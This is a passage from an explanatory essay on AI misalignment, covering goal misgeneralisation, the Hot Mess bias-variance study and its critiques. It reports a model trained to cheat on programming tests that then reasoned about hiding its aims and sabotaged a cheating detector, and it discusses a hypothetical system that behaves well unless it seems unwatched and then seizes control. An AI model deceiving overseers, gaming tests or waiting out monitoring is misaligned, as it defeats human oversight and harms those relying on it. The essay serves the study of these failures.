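Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) replies to an earlier version of the argument. He thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for training because nobody was steering it, whereas developers choose the situations and rewards, look at the results, and train again. He considers animal breeding a closer analogy. If people had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks those humans would quite likely have both traits across the range of behaviour we see today. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, the breeding might not fail until their abilities were far beyond those of humans today.

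Dogs offer some support for this, because breeders have made most of them far gentler towards people than wolves are. But breeders get the traits they check for, along with whatever comes with them. People who bred pugs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Breeders could at least see that fault, whereas a fault in an AI's goals might appear only in situations that nobody has tested. Breeders also start with an animal whose nature is fairly well understood.

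Christiano also disputes that conditions would change suddenly. In Yudkowsky's argument, a system acquires its drives at a low level of intelligence and keeps them at a much higher one. Christiano expects developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually rises, so they could correct each drive as it began to cause trouble. This seems right for most of the changes a system will meet, but it's less convincing for the first real chance to take control of the valley. To rehearse that, the officials would have to either fake the chance, which a capable system may recognise, or give it a real one.

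We also can't tell which drive to expect by counting the drives that fit the training. Neural networks seem to favour simple ways of fitting their training data, so the number of complicated alternatives may matter little compared with whether the intended goal is among the simple ones. For a CoinRun agent it wasn't, since moving right takes less learning than recognising a coin. A language model already has concepts of honesty and harm before anyone trains it to act on them, so it might easily learn the goal "be honest with the residents", but it might learn "say what the residents want to hear" just as easily.

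Some of the differences between evolution and AI training count against optimism. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that love and friendship arose from features of our ancestors' lives, such as finding mates and cooperating in small groups, that are missing from AI training. An AI could therefore end up less like us than the analogy with evolution suggests. But developers can train an AI directly on kind behaviour, which natural selection never did with our ancestors.

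The early steps of the argument are well supported. CoinRun clearly illustrates them, and even Christiano agrees that at some level of capability a very wide range of motives would lead to good behaviour in training. The later steps are much less secure, because they depend on how far the drives diverge and how many divergences developers catch in time. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their conclusion would change if every problem appeared early and had an easy solution. But they expect some problems to appear only after an AI has reflected on its own goals for a long time or has built other AIs.

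### Learning to cheat, and what came with it

Experiments on language models have produced goals harder to predict than moving right. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model, now an old one, about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit with a success signal before the tests could run. Then they trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheats worked.

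The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it began to behave badly in ways that no reward had encouraged. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide its real aims behind a reassuring answer. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts, and the detectors it produced were on average 65 per cent as effective as normal ones. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still behaved badly on longer tasks where it acted by itself.

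A likely explanation is that in the text the model had learned from, people who cheat often do other bad things too. Rewarding cheating would then have strengthened a whole character, of which cheating was one part. The researchers tested this with inoculation prompting, which Mallen and Shlegeris describe. When an instruction during training said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

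The reward was the same in both cases, and the model earned it in much the same way. Only the meaning of the behaviour had changed, yet the model generalised differently, and nobody could have predicted this by reading the reward function. The study also shows that a wrong target and an unforeseen goal can occur together. The tests rewarded cheating, which was a fault in the reward, but no version of the reward function rewarded sabotaging a detector. The rates are weak evidence about released models, because the researchers chose tasks they knew were open to cheating and made sure the model knew how to cheat.

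### Splitting errors into bias and variance

In all of these experiments, a system went wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of what AI models get wrong is like this. They divide a system's average error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the system's average result lies from the right one, and *variance* is how much its results scatter around their average. One definition of incoherence is variance divided by error. This ratio is 0 if the system always goes wrong in the same way and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

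To see how this works, imagine that the officials want the lake's water level at 100 centimetres and run each of three systems many times:

| Water levels reached | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 half the time, 110 half the time | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 half the time, 120 half the time | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The first two systems are equally inaccurate, but only the first behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong level.

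Hägele and colleagues tested four kinds of model from 2025, all now old, on tasks with definite right answers, including science questions, software repairs, and multiple-choice questions about AI risk. They usually ran each task at least 30 times per model. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on KL divergence, and other versions gave similar results.

The clearest finding is that, in every setting tested, incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer tasks are often harder, but the pattern also appeared across different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were considerably more scattered. Telling a model to spend longer on every question had a much smaller effect, and in most models it slightly reduced incoherence.

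The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions is noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so greater size helped the networks learn where to go more than it helped them get there reliably.

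Hägele and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The first is that small errors build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. The second is that a language model isn't an optimiser by nature. Almost none of the ways such a system could behave involve steadily pursuing one fixed goal, so they expect that training a model to do this will take considerable effort.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In the summary on Anthropic's website, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They split bias into two gaps, the first between the intended objective and the one used in training, and the second between the training objective and what the model does. Together with variance, these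 correspond closely to the three explanations for the drained basin. Their tasks had little wrong with their objectives, but where an objective is poor, they worry that the first gap would come to dominate the error as models improve, because the second gap and the variance shrink and the first gap doesn't.

### Whether incoherence is reassuring

The paper drew strong objections, many of them in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* and the discussion below it. One is that incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. A system with a bias² of 1 and a variance of 1 has an incoherence of 0.5. If training cuts these to 0.01 and 0.09, incoherence rises to 0.9 even though total error has fallen by a factor of 20. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. The word "incoherence" also suggests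 that a system can't hold to a plan, which the number doesn't measure.

Another objection is that bias can come from lack of ability as well as from a wrong aim. The small networks that failed to reach the lowest point weren't aiming at some other point. Their improvement with size is therefore weak evidence about whether a very capable system would have the right goal.

The argument that optimisers are rare among possible systems is also weaker than it looks, because systems that write grammatical English are just as rare and training finds those without much trouble. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, accepts this comparison but replies that every useful property takes work to train, so what matters is whether a model becomes a reliable optimiser before or after it acquires the right aim.

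*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* challenges the finding about length. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a longer one can lead to several. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't remove this problem.

A more serious difficulty for the lake's officials is that a deliberate act can count as variance if it is rare. A system might run the lake perfectly unless some detail of its instructions suggests that nobody is watching, in which case it takes over the valley. If that detail turns up in one run out of 100, and a takeover counts as an error of 1 and everything else as 0, then bias² is 0.0001 and variance is 0.0099, so incoherence is 99 per cent. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a scheming system would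 show up as bias, because it would consistently reach an outcome that people don't want. That is true of a system that acts on its plan in most runs, but one that waits for a rare opportunity would show up mostly as variance, and would show no error at all if the opportunity never came up in testing.

Sohl-Dickstein accepted that the original summary was sloppy in places, and he and his colleagues revised it to make clear that they study only the make-up of errors. He still thinks low bias with higher variance is much better than the reverse, because a system that pursues the wrong thing in one run will probably not pursue the same thing in the next. This inconsistency would make it hard for many copies to work towards a shared bad end, or for one copy to keep to a plan for months. He also expects measurements of how errors change to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better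 than thought experiments do. That may be right for tasks with known correct answers, but nobody has a correct answer for the future of a valley to measure errors against.

Even if incoherence dominates, it may be several different faults. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* distinguishes a model that has lost track of an instruction it read much earlier, a model that never checked for a danger it could easily have found, and a model that understood the situation and still chose badly. The essay predicts, without testing this, that lost instructions explain most of the effect of length.

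### Disorder that an optimiser aimed at

Variance also differs from what people usually mean by disorder. Suppose the officials come back to find the valley covered in crooked trenches, with heaps of reeds on the roads and half the fields under water. Although this looks like a malfunction, each trench may carry silt away from a sensor, each heap may be placed to keep dust off the water, and the flooded fields may be the easiest place to put the dirty overflow. If the system ran again from the same start, it might produce almost the same valley, which would mean its variance was low.

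People see order when things are arranged for purposes they recognise. An optimiser with a narrow target has no reason to keep fields dry or roads clear unless doing so affects its score, so it will use them in whatever way raises that score. The result can look more random as the search gets better, because the best plan is less likely to resemble one a person would draw up. The extreme case is Marklund and colleagues' uninformed reward, for which the highest-scoring state would look like noise to everyone except the agent that built it.

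Random behaviour can also be part of a good plan. Inspectors will soon catch a system that dumps dirty water on the same night every week, so it does better to choose the nights at random. Its actions vary widely from run to run, but the dirty water ends up downstream every time. A commenter on the Hot Mess paper made the same point about games such as poker, where the best strategy is partly random, so a perfect player would count as highly incoherent. Officials checking for consistency should therefore compare the outcomes of each run as well as the system's actions.

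They can also disturb the result and see what happens. If the trench was an accident, it will probably stay filled after someone fills it in, but if the system was using the trench, the system will dig it again or find another way to move the silt.

Langosco and colleagues turned a similar idea into a calculation. They compared whether a system's recorded path through a small grid fit better with pursuing some goal or with following a fixed rule without one. One policy reliably walked to where its target had been during training, and the calculation gave a 99.99 per cent probability that it was pursuing a goal, though the wrong one. Another policy had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The probability that it was pursuing a goal was only 7 per cent.

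For this calculation, they had to list every goal the system might have, which was easy because each goal was a square on the grid. They say that making a useful list is generally hard in larger settings. In the trenches example, an observer whose list contains only clean lakes and good harvests would find that no goal on it explains the valley, and would wrongly conclude that the system had no goal.

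### Which test and which remedy

No single observation separates the three faults, but a few of them together usually can:

| Observation | Wrong target | Unforeseen goal | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the training reward | High | Low in new situations | Uneven |
| What repeated runs achieve | Much the same | Much the same | Varies |
| Effect of retraining with a corrected reward | Behaviour changes with it | Little, since the reward had no error | The scatter remains |
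| Choice when the learned goal and the reward conflict | Follows the reward | Follows the learned goal | No steady preference |

The remedy for a wrong target is to correct the reward or limit how hard the system optimises it. If the officials reward living fish as well as clean water and retrain the system, it should stop draining the basin, although it may exploit something else they left out.

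For an unforeseen goal, designers need training situations in which the possible goals lead to different actions. *CoinRun* describes a method that needed no new reward information. An agent that kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere went back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. Designers can also search for the learned goal inside the network. If they don't find it there, they have to guess it before they can design a situation in which it conflicts with the intended goal, and a system that recognises the test may behave as they hope.

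Incoherence calls for the precautions people take against accidents. The officials can break long tasks into short ones, have someone check the pumps, and avoid steps they can't reverse. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* suggests repeating the relevant instruction just before a risky decision. If the system then acts correctly, it had lost track of the instruction. If it acts correctly only after getting a way to ask for more information, it had failed to check. If it still fails after both changes, the cause probably has more to do with what the system values.

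Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging the answers from several attempts reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts. This is harder to do with a real lake, because the system can't drain the basin several times and average the results. But it could draft a plan several times and carry out the version that appears in most of the drafts.

Averaging leaves bias unchanged, so whether it helps depends on which fault the system has. If a confused system proposes draining the basin in 20 per cent of its plans, a majority vote among three independent plans lowers the chance of choosing to drain it to about 10 per cent. If a system with a wrong target proposes draining it in 80 per cent of its plans, the same vote raises the chance to about 90 per cent.
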